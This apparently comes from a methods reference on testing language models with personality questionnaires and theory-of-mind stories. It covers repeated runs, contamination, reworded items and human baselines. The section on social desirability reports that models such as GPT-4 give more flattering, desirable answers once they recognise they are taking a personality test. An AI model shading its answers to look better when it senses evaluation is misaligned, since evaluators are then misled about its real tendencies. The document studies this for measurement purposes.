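When a model repeats a long answer almost word for word, this can also suggest recall. Suppose at every step a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Two one-token answers would match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, but two 50-token answers would match only about once in 20,000 pairs. If a model at a temperature of 1 writes nearly the same paragraph about an inkblot in several fresh sessions, its probabilities must be far more concentrated than this, as they tend to be for memorised passages.

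A model may repeat a reply word for word because it memorized the reply or because post-training taught it a stock phrase, such as a refusal. Finding the repeated paragraph in a published source would make recall much more certain for that paragraph, but it wouldn't show that recall had changed the score. Varied wording doesn't rule out memory, because a model can paraphrase what it has learned about a card.

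### A thousand runs that are worth about twelve

Since runs are cheap, researchers can easily collect thousands of answers and report an average that looks extremely precise. Suppose a researcher words a questionnaire's instructions in ten ways and runs each wording 100 times. The model's average score differs between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and runs with the same wording vary by 0.2. The standard error of the overall average is

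*√(0.5² / 10 + 0.2² / 1,000) = √(0.025 + 0.00004) ≈ 0.16*

If the researcher treats the 1,000 runs as independent, they will divide the overall standard deviation of about 0.54 by √1,000 and get a standard error of 0.017, which is roughly ten times too small. For an average score of 3.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval should run from about 3.24 to 3.96, but the mistaken one runs from 3.57 to 3.63.

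Runs with the same wording correlate at 0.86 in this example (0.25 / 0.29). The 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for responses within one Rorschach session. Raising the number of runs per wording to 10,000 would leave the standard error at 0.16, whereas using 40 wordings with one run each would cut it to 0.085. The wording term can be left out of the standard error only if the researcher is interested in just those ten wordings.

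To avoid this mistake, Lin's workflow paper recommends making each run a complete administration in an independent session. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show that a model's earlier answers can shape its later ones, as in the Rorschach sessions. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a 120-item personality questionnaire three times at a temperature of 0. All three runs agreed on 86.67 per cent of the items when the model answered each item in isolation, and on 91.67 per cent when its earlier answers stayed in the conversation. In a test with temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, keeping the earlier answers raised agreement from 41 to 72 per cent.

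Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or a stopping rule chosen in advance. For example, a researcher could continue until the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average score is no wider than ±0.2 on a five-point scale. In the example above, this would take about seven runs of a single wording, but the same precision across wordings would take about 31 wordings with one run each. It also makes sense to set a minimum number of runs, because the first few may agree by luck.

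The analysis should then account for clusters in the data. A cluster is the smallest unit that the researcher sampled or changed independently, such as a session, a wording or a model. Lin cites work showing that ignoring clusters can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more. Lin's simplest option is to average the answers within each cluster and analyse the averages. Multilevel models, which estimate the variation within and between clusters together, keep more of the information, but Lin suggests using at least about 20 language models for stable estimates. With fewer than five, Lin recommends treating the results as a description of those particular models.

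### Re-running a test until the answers agree

Unlike Lin's stopping rule, which keeps every run, the rule in the benchmark *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) discards some. *PTCBENCH* measured how models' personality scores change when the prompt describes a situation, such as being in a bar or losing a job. It used the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, and collected 39,240 records from four models and two agent systems.

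Yu and colleagues ran each assessment three times at a temperature of 0.2, according to their paper's appendix. They accepted a score only if the intraclass correlation coefficient for the average of the runs exceeded 0.8, and otherwise re-ran the trial. They present this as a safeguard for reliability.

The threshold is more lenient than it looks, because an average of several runs is more reliable than one run. If r is the ICC of a single run and k is the number of runs, then

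*ICC of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

The average of three runs passes the 0.8 threshold when r is above 0.57. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) treats the averaged figure as an upper bound and the single-run figure as the realistic guide to giving a test once. For GPT-4o-mini without a situation, Yu and colleagues report 0.91 for the average but 0.67 for a single run.

Re-running also selects for stability, which is a bigger problem. If only 30 per cent of a model's trials met the threshold, the program would need about three attempts per score, but every accepted score would still look reliable. A model could fail only if the program eventually stopped retrying.

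The rule can also change the average score. Suppose a model scores 50 for agreeableness in 70 per cent of runs and 30 in the rest, so its true average is 44. If a trial passes only when all three runs give the same score, 34.3 per cent of trials pass with a score of 50 (0.7³) and 2.7 per cent pass with a score of 30 (0.3³). High scores make up 93 per cent of the accepted trials, so the reported average is about 48.5. The filter makes the model look both more consistent and more agreeable than it is. If the higher score came from remembered answers, the filter would also exaggerate the effect of memory.

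Yu and colleagues conclude that models have a "stable and reproducible native personality baseline". Some models may have one, but scores that have passed this filter can't show it. The share of trials that failed at the first attempt and the average scores from all first attempts would be better evidence.

The second test in PTCBench isn't independent of the first either. When the model retakes the questionnaire in a new situation, the prompt lists its earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers. The model may repeat those answers, or change them because the prompt stresses that the situation is new. A control retest that included the earlier answers but no new situation would show how much of the change comes from the situation.

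## Reworded and newly written questionnaire items

Answers that a model has memorized can be as consistent as any others, so giving it a questionnaire a hundred times won't show whether the items were in its training data. Researchers have to change the items, most easily by rewording the published ones.

Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reworded the items of five personality questionnaires: the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), the HEXACO-100, the 60-item IPIP-NEO, the 20-item Mini-IPIP and the Ten Item Personality Measure. They used models such as GPT-4o to change each item's structure while keeping its purpose, then compared the new version with the original using a sentence-similarity model. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they had the item reworded again, with human supervision where needed.

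Two OpenAI models and three small Llama models answered the reworded questionnaires, with 100 runs at or near a temperature of 0. Agreeableness averaged between 3.8 and 4.5 on all the five-point questionnaires except the HEXACO-100, where it averaged between 2.9 and 3.6. Neuroticism varied much more than agreeableness.

| Neuroticism, 1 to 5 | BFI-44 | HEXACO-100 | Mini-IPIP | IPIP-NEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
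| GPT-4 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The HEXACO column shows emotionality, which only partly overlaps with neuroticism. The other three questionnaires all measure neuroticism, yet Llama 3.1 scored 3.4 on one and 1.6 on another. Llama 3.2 scored 2.0 for extraversion on the Mini-IPIP and 4.2 on the IPIP-NEO, although both questionnaires draw on the same pool of items.

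Bhandari and colleagues present the rewording as a way to remove contamination, but they report no scores for the original wording, so their results can't show whether rewording changed anything.

### Close enough to compare, different enough to be new

A reworded item has to keep the meaning of the original, or the two scores won't be comparable, but it has to differ enough that remembering the original doesn't help. "Talks a lot" means the same as the BFI-44 item "is talkative" but is almost as familiar. "Keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say" is much less familiar, but a talkative person who knows when to stop might disagree with it.

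The 0.7 threshold addresses only the first requirement, because it rejects versions that have moved too far from the original but accepts versions that have barely changed. An upper limit would help, though nobody knows how low the similarity must be before a model's memory of the original item stops affecting its answers. Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to the direction of scoring. "Worries a lot" and "rarely worries" need opposite scoring, but a similarity model may rate them as close because both are about worrying.

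Psychologists handle this problem in human test-takers with parallel forms. They write more items than they need, give them all to the same people, and sort them into two forms with matching averages and spreads. If the forms are truly parallel, the correlation between people's scores on them equals the reliability of either form. A similarity score can't replace the human answers used to match the forms.

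Lin uses "parallel-forms reliability" more loosely for language models, to mean consistency across prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. Good agreement shows that a result doesn't depend on one phrasing, but it doesn't rule out memory, because close paraphrases may all trigger the same remembered answer.

Any comparison between forms also needs a baseline for how often the model gives the same answer when an identical item is repeated. If it does so 70 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent of its answers stay the same after rewording, the new wording has made almost no difference.

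### Training texts with the same meaning

Rewording an item may not make it new to the model, because the training data can include texts that match it in meaning but not in wording. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such texts soft contamination.

Researchers searched 1 per cent of Olmo 3's base training data and all of its fine-tuning data for texts equivalent to the problems in two programming tests. They found at least one equivalent text for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76 per cent of the harder CodeForces problems.

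They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the problems in a test, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent. The gain was about the same whether the copies were exact or rewritten, and whether or not the model had trained on the problems being tested. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles did not improve, so the model had become better at MuSR problems without becoming better at mysteries in general.

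The other tests gave different results. On MBPP, training on exact copies of some problems raised accuracy from 46 to 63 per cent on those problems but only to 49 per cent on the rest. Training on rewritten copies raised it to about 54 per cent on both groups. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewritten copies barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy from 37 to 28 per cent.

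In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 rewritten MuSR problems into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Compared with training on clean data, this raised three models' accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points on problems with copies in the training data and by 10 to 11 points on the others. They based the amount of rewritten problems on how often they had found equivalents of MBPP problems, which are simple and common. They found no natural equivalents of MuSR problems, so the amount is realistic only for familiar kinds of task.

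These are all problems with right answers, so we can infer little about personality scores from the size of the gains. But soft contamination is likely for questionnaires, because they contain so many near-synonyms. A researcher who rewords "is talkative" as "talks a lot" has written something very close to "Don't talk a lot", a published item from the International Personality Item Pool.

The gains on problems without copies in training raise the possibility that a model trained on many completed questionnaires could learn a general way of answering them and apply it to newly written items. This would count as a genuine response pattern as defined earlier, since it carries over to new items, but it might not extend beyond questionnaires. Whether this happens is unknown.

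### Verbatim memory and memory spread over many texts

The MMLU audit described earlier, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, also tested rewording. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each of about 100 questions: a paraphrase, and an indirect version that replaced the names of key people or things with descriptions. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5 per cent on the originals to 56.4 per cent on the paraphrases and 54.5 per cent on the indirect versions. The paper's breakdown by subject gives 66.0 per cent for the originals, so the drop on the indirect versions could be 7 or 11.5 points. No people answered the new versions, so some of that drop may also come from questions that became harder or less clear.

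The paper distinguishes verbatim memory from what it calls distributed memorisation, in which a model has learned the content of a question but not its exact wording. It argues that paraphrasing helps against verbatim memory, but that only material with new content helps against distributed memorisation.

It gives DeepSeek-R1 as its example of distributed memorisation. When the researchers hid one of the wrong options, R1's reconstruction shared at least half its words with the original in 76.6 per cent of cases but never matched it exactly. The other five models produced exact matches 13 to 21 per cent of the time. R1 also never filled in a missing word correctly, which the others did at least half the time.

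An error in extracting R1's answers could explain these results just as well. R1 writes long reasoning before it answers, and a long text can easily contain half the words of an option without matching it exactly. R1 also got only 29 per cent of the original questions right, which is implausibly low for such a capable model, given that guessing would give 25 per cent.

The distinction still makes sense, and for questionnaires it matters more than the figures do. A model gets its general idea of extraversion from novels, magazine quizzes and advice columns as well as from the tests, so paraphrasing an item can't stop the model from using that idea.

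### More items, more desirable answers

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (PNAS Nexus, 2024) shows how much this kind of knowledge might affect scores. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its scores for extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Both changes exceed one standard deviation of human scores.

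Every model Salecha and colleagues tested shifted in the same direction when given ten items at a time instead of one. The average shift was 0.98 human standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. They infer that the models recognise a personality test and then give more socially desirable answers. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time.

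The researchers paraphrased the questionnaire by hand to check whether memorised items caused the shift, and the shift was about as large as before. Random item order and different temperatures also made little difference. When they reworded all the items so that agreement meant a lower score, the shift fell by about half, to 0.54 human standard deviations. A tendency to agree with statements may therefore explain part of the shift but not all of it.

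The paraphrase test shows that the shift doesn't depend on exact wording. Salecha and colleagues compared the size of the shift in the two versions, not the scores, so the test doesn't show how much memory contributes to the scores.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) tested four OpenAI models with questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle, presenting either one item per request or all items together. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave healthier answers when they saw the items together. GPT-4o mini's depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. O'Malley suggests that this shift may have causes besides social desirability bias. A longer prompt might also produce a more formal, clinical style of answer, or mixing positive and negative items might pull answers towards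 the middle of the scale.

O'Malley told the models to answer as a random member of the public, and in all 14 comparisons the shift also moved the score closer to the published average for the general population. So the models may also have portrayed a typical person better once they could see what the questionnaire was about, by drawing on the published norms, general knowledge, or both. This explanation doesn't apply to the results from Salecha and colleagues, who didn't give their models such a role.

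### Items rewritten to hide the trait

Most rewording leaves the trait obvious, so a model can pick the better-sounding answer without having memorised the item. Han and colleagues found that models almost always matched published items to the right trait. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the trait harder to identify by rewriting all 84 items of the BFI-44 and the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40). They replaced trait words with concrete behaviour and kept the direction of scoring. The long version of "is talkative" quoted above comes from their paper. "Has a forgiving nature" became "meets a friend for coffee a week after that friend let them down badly".

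Disguising the items only partly hid what they measured. Song and colleagues showed eight open models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. With the disguised items, the average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for the BFI-44 and from 0.70 to 0.63 for the PVQ-40.

Even so, the models' answers became less consistent. Song and colleagues measured consistency with eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in a model's item scores that the underlying trait explains. η² would be 1 if a model gave the same score to every item for a given trait, such as 4 for every extraversion item and 2 for every neuroticism item. On the BFI-44, η² fell from 0.49 to 0.24, while grouping the items at random would give 0.09. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, while random grouping would give 0.23. This smaller drop was not statistically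 significant.

Song and colleagues conclude that models answer consistently partly because they can identify what the items measure. That is plausible, but the rewriting also removed familiar wording and made the items narrower. People might also answer the rewritten items less consistently, since someone who does a thorough job may still skip the last page of a document. The checks on the rewritten items used only models and a similarity program.

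A second comparison, in which Song and colleagues gave both versions to four models before and after post-training, comes closer to separating the causes. Post-training raised the average η² from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original PVQ-40 items but left it at 0.45 on the rewritten ones. The published wording therefore gave no advantage before post-training, even though it would already have appeared in the models' pretraining data. This fits the idea that post-training teaches models to give a particular answer when an item makes clear which value it measures. But the result comes from four pairs of models, and the BFI-44 showed no such pattern.

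### Agreement between forms, and with behaviour

If a questionnaire score reflects a general tendency, it should also predict what the model writes when it isn't answering a questionnaire. Psychologists call such an outside measure a criterion. Song and colleagues used 104 real requests for advice, opinions or ideas, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had used ratings from 681 people to link the replies to traits and values. The researchers calculated the log-probability each model assigned to each reply, averaged these for every trait, ranked the traits, and compared this ranking with the one from the questionnaires. The table gives the average rank correlations.

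| | Values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short published questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Published and rewritten items | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Long published questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short published questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Rewritten items and replies | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The agreement in the first row is less informative than it sounds, because the short questionnaires, the BFI-10 and the PVQ-21, take most of their content from the long ones. A model that had memorized particular items would therefore give similar results on both. The second row is more useful. A model's ranking of traits stayed fairly stable after the items were thoroughly reworded, which suggests that the ranking doesn't come mainly from memory of exact wording.

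The low correlations with the replies are harder to interpret, because the replies may be a poor criterion. The models' probabilities for replies linked to the same trait were no more alike than those for replies grouped at random. To check this, Song and colleagues replaced the probabilities with people's ratings of how similar each reply was to their own thinking. The ratings showed the expected grouping for values but not clearly for the Big Five. The replies may therefore not measure personality well enough to reveal a tendency even if the models have one, so the evidence is weaker for personality than for values.

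Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, combined reworded items, a human comparison group and tests of behaviour. They gave 17 models published questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. GPT-5 drafted a reworded version of each item, and two researchers corrected it. Unlike Bhandari and colleagues, they gave both versions to 150 people in the United States as well as to the models.

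Jung and colleagues measured the share of answers that stayed the same. Most models fell within the range they set from the human results, and only the two smallest Gemma 3 models fell below it on every run of the racism questionnaire. The range is generous, since it excludes only models that would be outliers among people. They also acknowledge that people took both versions in one session and may have remembered their first answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers than rewording did, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

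Jung and colleagues state that the new versions control for contamination because they are not in the training data. They control for exposure to the exact wording, but not to texts with the same meaning.

To measure behaviour, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving house, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with one another roughly as people's do, with a correlation of 0.47 between racism and sexism, but they correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with words like "warm" and "generous", which can count against women in hiring.

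With only 16 models compared, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the weaker correlations can't be distinguished from zero. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, contamination would have little to do with the mismatch, because a model could give the approved answer to a blunt statement it had never seen.

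So behaviour is a useful check on whether a score means anything outside the questionnaire, but a poor test of whether the model remembers the answers. A score that predicts behaviour can't come only from remembered answers, but failure to predict behaviour may be due to memory, safety training or a badly chosen task.

### When two forms give different scores

If a model scores 4.1 for extraversion on the published items and 3.7 on reworded ones, memory is only one possible reason. Another is that the model may favour one end of the answer scale regardless of the item's content, as Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) describe in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and estimated that this bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent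 of the variation between people.

In their account, an answer combines the trait level (θ), the bias (b) and noise. The bias raises the score on ordinary items and lowers it on reverse-scored ones. If p is the share of reverse-scored items, the expected score is therefore

*score = θ + b × (1 − 2p)*

A model with a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of 0.5 would score 3.7 on a form with no reverse-scored items and 3.2 on a form where half are reverse-scored. The two forms would differ by half a point without any effect of memory. Two forms with no reverse-scored items would agree well, but partly because they share the bias.

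Each explanation calls for a different extra condition.

| Possible cause of the difference | Condition to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Repeat the original items in fresh sessions | Repeats differ by as much as the two forms do |
| Changed meaning or difficulty | Give both forms to people | People's scores change too |
| Bias towards one end of the scale | Use the same share of reverse-scored items in both forms | The difference disappears |
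| General sensitivity to wording | Write unpublished items and reword them in the same way | Scores on these items change as much |
| Memory of the published wording | All of the above | A difference remains only for the published items |

The unpublished items matter most for detecting memory, and none of the studies of reworded questionnaires described here included them. With such items, a researcher can compare two differences:

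*memory effect = (published − reworded) − (unpublished − reworded unpublished)*

Suppose a model scores 4.1 on the published items and 3.7 on their rewordings, a drop of 0.4. If it scores 3.6 on the unpublished items and 3.5 on their rewordings, a drop of 0.1, the 0.3-point difference between the drops is attributed to memory. This comparison requires both sets of rewordings to differ equally from their originals. If rewording also changes people's scores, the researcher must first subtract that change from each drop.

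This calculation detects only the part of memory that depends on wording. If soft contamination raises the scores on the published items and their rewordings equally, the estimated effect is zero even though the model has learned its answers from text about the test.

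## False-belief and faux pas stories: new items and repeated sessions together

Unlike questionnaire items, stories about false beliefs have right answers, and a researcher can often reverse the answer by changing one detail.

In the best-known false-belief story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker is asked where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, but anyone who confuses Sally's belief with the facts will say the box. Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer story. In an unexpected-contents story, someone finds a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the test-taker is asked what that person thinks is inside. Both kinds test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, and children usually start to pass at about age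 four. Both date from the 1980s and appear in many articles and textbooks, so a model could have learned the answers, or at least the plots.

### Forty new stories and eight small changes

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models on 40 new stories instead of published ones. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 solved 90 per cent of the stories in their original form. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language.

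The first version of that study appeared in February 2023. Ullman (2023) replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which altered one story of each kind in four different ways. Each change should have made the original answer wrong, but GPT-3.5 still preferred it.

| Change to the story | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
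| Sam, who finds the bag, can't read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her what is inside | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| John's cat moves between transparent containers | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

These figures are for sentences such as "She believes that the bag is full of". The result was less clear for "She loves eating". With the transparent bag, the model continued this sentence with "popcorn" more often than "chocolate", but an accidental double space in the story reversed that preference.

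Ullman argues that a failure like this should outweigh many successes. If a machine can multiply 5 by 5 and 3 by 7 but not 213 by 261, it has probably memorised a table. Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 stories, and that a model might fail simply because it doesn't understand transparency. I think both are right, because a few failures can show that a model lacks a general method without showing how often it fails or why.

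Kosinski then made the test much stricter by giving each story three controls in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam has looked inside the bag. He also added a mirror image of all four versions, with the two contents or locations swapped. To solve one task, a model had to answer 16 questions correctly. After these additions and some revisions to the stories, text-davinci-003 solved 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent.

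Kosinski compares GPT-4's result to that of six-year-olds, but studies of children normally use more lenient scoring. The strict rule also magnifies small error rates. If errors were independent, a model that answered 90 per cent of questions correctly would solve only about 19 per cent of tasks (0.9¹⁶).

The mirror images guard against a shortcut that new wording would not remove. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) give the example of a fork that someone moves from the kitchen to the bedroom. A model may predict that the fork's owner will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. If the fork starts in the bedroom instead, that prediction is wrong.

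A model could still have learned the general plot of such stories. Kosinski accepts that some exposure is inevitable and argues that children learn from stories too. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest testing other explanations, such as associative learning, as researchers do with animals.

### From 97.5 per cent to 0

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied Ullman's changes to more of Kosinski's stories. They gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions at temperature 0. On the original unexpected-transfer stories, it answered 97.5 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly. It scored 0 per cent when the object was on a container instead of in it, where anyone entering the room could see it, and also when the containers were transparent. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 71.4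 and 66.7 per cent on these two changes respectively.

Lin cites the fall to 0 as evidence that GPT-4 relies on superficial cues. But the change reverses the right answer, so a model that always names the first location will score 100 per cent on the original stories and 0 on the altered ones. The fall therefore shows that GPT-4 kept giving the same kind of answer. The older model's higher score doesn't have to mean that it understood more, since a model that always names the object's current location will get every altered story right and every original wrong. The number of altered stories may also have been small. A score of 71.4 per cent matches 10 right answers out of 14, which could come from two questions on each of seven stories.

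Shapira and colleagues generated the answers several times with similar results, so the failure was not due to chance. They also tested directly for contamination with SocialIQa, a set of questions about social situations that has a public and a secret test set. They drew 11 random samples of 100 questions from each. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 did significantly better on the public questions than on the secret ones, but Shapira and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

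Exposure to a test doesn't guarantee a good score. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. On a BIG-bench task about what people know and believe, GPT-4 got 43 per cent right, less than the 63 per cent it would have got by always choosing the most common answer.

### Five tests, fifteen sessions each

None of these studies gave the stories to a new group of people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, published in Nature Human Behaviour, did so, and combined this with repeated sessions and newly written items. They used five tests:

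- false-belief stories of the Sally and Anne kind
- an irony test, in which a character may or may not mean what they say
- a faux pas test, in which someone unknowingly says something hurtful
- a hinting test, in which a remark is really an indirect request
- the "strange stories", in which the test-taker explains why a character says or does something that isn't literally true

Strachan and colleagues ran every test 15 times on each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, starting a new chat each time. For the four tests that were already public, they also wrote new items with the same logic but different details. About 50 people took each test (250 in all), and another 1,657 were in follow-up experiments. The table compares each model with people on the original items.

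| Test | Original + new items | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 4 + 3 | both near-perfect | both near-perfect | both near-perfect |
| Irony | 12 + 0 | better | worse | worse |
| Faux pas | 10 + 5 | worse | much worse | better |
| Hinting | 10 + 6 | better | no clear difference | worse |
| Strange stories | 8 + 4 | better | no clear difference | worse |

If a model had memorised the published items, it should do worse on the new ones. GPT-4 didn't do significantly worse on the new items in any test. The only significant drop was GPT-3.5's on the faux pas test. Llama 2 did better on the new hinting items than on the old ones.

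These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a memory effect. The original items always came first, and the new ones followed in the same chat. GPT-3.5 made fewer errors later in the irony test than at the start, so practice within a session may have hidden a drop in performance on the new items. A random order would have prevented this.

The new items were also few. Suppose a model's success rate varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between ten old stories and five new ones is then

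*√(20² / 10 + 20² / 5) ≈ 11 points*

even with a thousand sessions. A memory effect of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Using people to adjust for difficulty

New items may also differ in difficulty from the old ones. The adjustment outlined at the start of this reference subtracts the change in people's scores:

*memory effect = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)*

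In an invented example, a model scores 95 per cent on the old items and 80 per cent on the new ones, while people score 90 and 85. The model loses 15 points and people lose 5, so the estimated memory effect is 10 points.

This estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **People have not learned the old items.** If some of them met the stories in a psychology course, and would otherwise have scored 87, the new items are really only 2 points harder. The memory effect is then 13 points.
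- **Scores are not at ceiling.** If people get everything right on both sets, the new items may still be harder, but their scores can't show it.
- **The new items are equally harder for people and the model.** If the new stories involve transparent containers, they might cost people 5 points and a model without any memory 12. Only 3 of the 15 points would then come from memory.

What counts as "equally harder" also depends on the scale. In the example, people's odds of a right answer fall from 9 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1. If the model's odds fell in the same proportion, its score without a memory effect would drop from 95 to about 92 per cent, and the estimated memory effect would rise from 10 points to 12. The choice of scale matters most when scores are close to 100 per cent.

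Strachan and colleagues compared scores on old and new items for people and for each model, but they didn't subtract one difference from the other. Their figures allow a rough calculation. They label the differences Z, but the reported values don't match the effect sizes they say they calculated from Z, so the values are probably differences in the proportion of points earned.

| Old score minus new score, in points | People | Model | Estimated memory effect |
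|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting, GPT-4 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Hinting, GPT-3.5 | −10 | −3 | 7 |
| Hinting, Llama 2 70B | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| Faux pas, GPT-3.5 | −10 | 10 | 20 |

The new hinting items were easier for people, so a small memory effect on the old items could explain why GPT-3.5's score barely changed, but so could noise. Llama 2's estimate is negative and larger in size, which is hard to explain by memory and suggests that the new items weren't easier by the same amount for everyone.

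One story may explain part of the more impressive 20 points on the faux pas test, because GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on all the others. If that story was one of the ten published ones, it alone could account for the model's 10-point difference. Strachan and colleagues also doubt that familiarity explains the difference, because GPT-3.5 did so badly on the published stories. The adjustment can't be made on the false-belief test because people and models all scored near the maximum.

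### A faux pas and a reluctance to commit

In one faux pas story, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house when Lisa visits and calls them horrible. The test-taker answers four questions, and Strachan and colleagues scored the last one, "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" The correct answer to the last question is "no" in every story. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the main evaluation relies on this single question, although the results were similar under other scoring methods.

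GPT-4 usually recognised that Jill would be hurt, but replied that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might identify several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely one but avoid committing to it.

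Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time. It could evidently make the inference, so it had failed earlier because it avoided committing to an answer. They suggest that OpenAI's training against unsupported statements may have caused this. Strictly speaking, GPT-4's original answer was defensible, because the story doesn't include what Lisa knew.

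Strachan and colleagues noticed that the right answer was still always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that simply assumed ignorance would also get a perfect score. They therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Amanda meets Michael, a former classmate who used to be awkward and write poetry. Depending on the ending, she tells him she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't there, asks where the bar is, or asks whether he still writes poetry. The first remark suggests that she hasn't recognised him, and the last that she has.

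GPT-4's answers changed with the endings, as people's did. For the neutral ending, 42 of its 90 answers were undecided, compared with 28 of 303 for people, which fits the idea that it avoids committing to an answer. Llama 2 didn't clearly distinguish the neutral ending from the one that implied the speaker knew. Its excellent score on the original test may therefore have come from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know.

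The five new faux pas stories in the main test had not exposed this habit, because the correct answer to them was also always "no". Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that their new items are a weak control for the false-belief and faux pas tests, because a shortcut that works on the original items can also work on the new ones.

### Why a model might fail an altered story

When a model gives the original story's answer to an altered version, it may have recalled the original or followed its familiar plot. It may also have failed because the alteration requires something besides theory of mind, such as knowing what a person can see through glass.

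Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did badly, and Hu and colleagues note that the models did significantly worse than people. Ullman had called the changes trivial, but Hu and colleagues' later paper, which Ullman co-wrote, recommends measuring people's performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

Some of the altered stories are also confusing. In the version with the cat on a box, John comes home and looks around the room, and the model has to complete "John will look for the cat on the". If John has seen the cat, he doesn't need to look for it. The story still mentions that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, which hints at a false belief.

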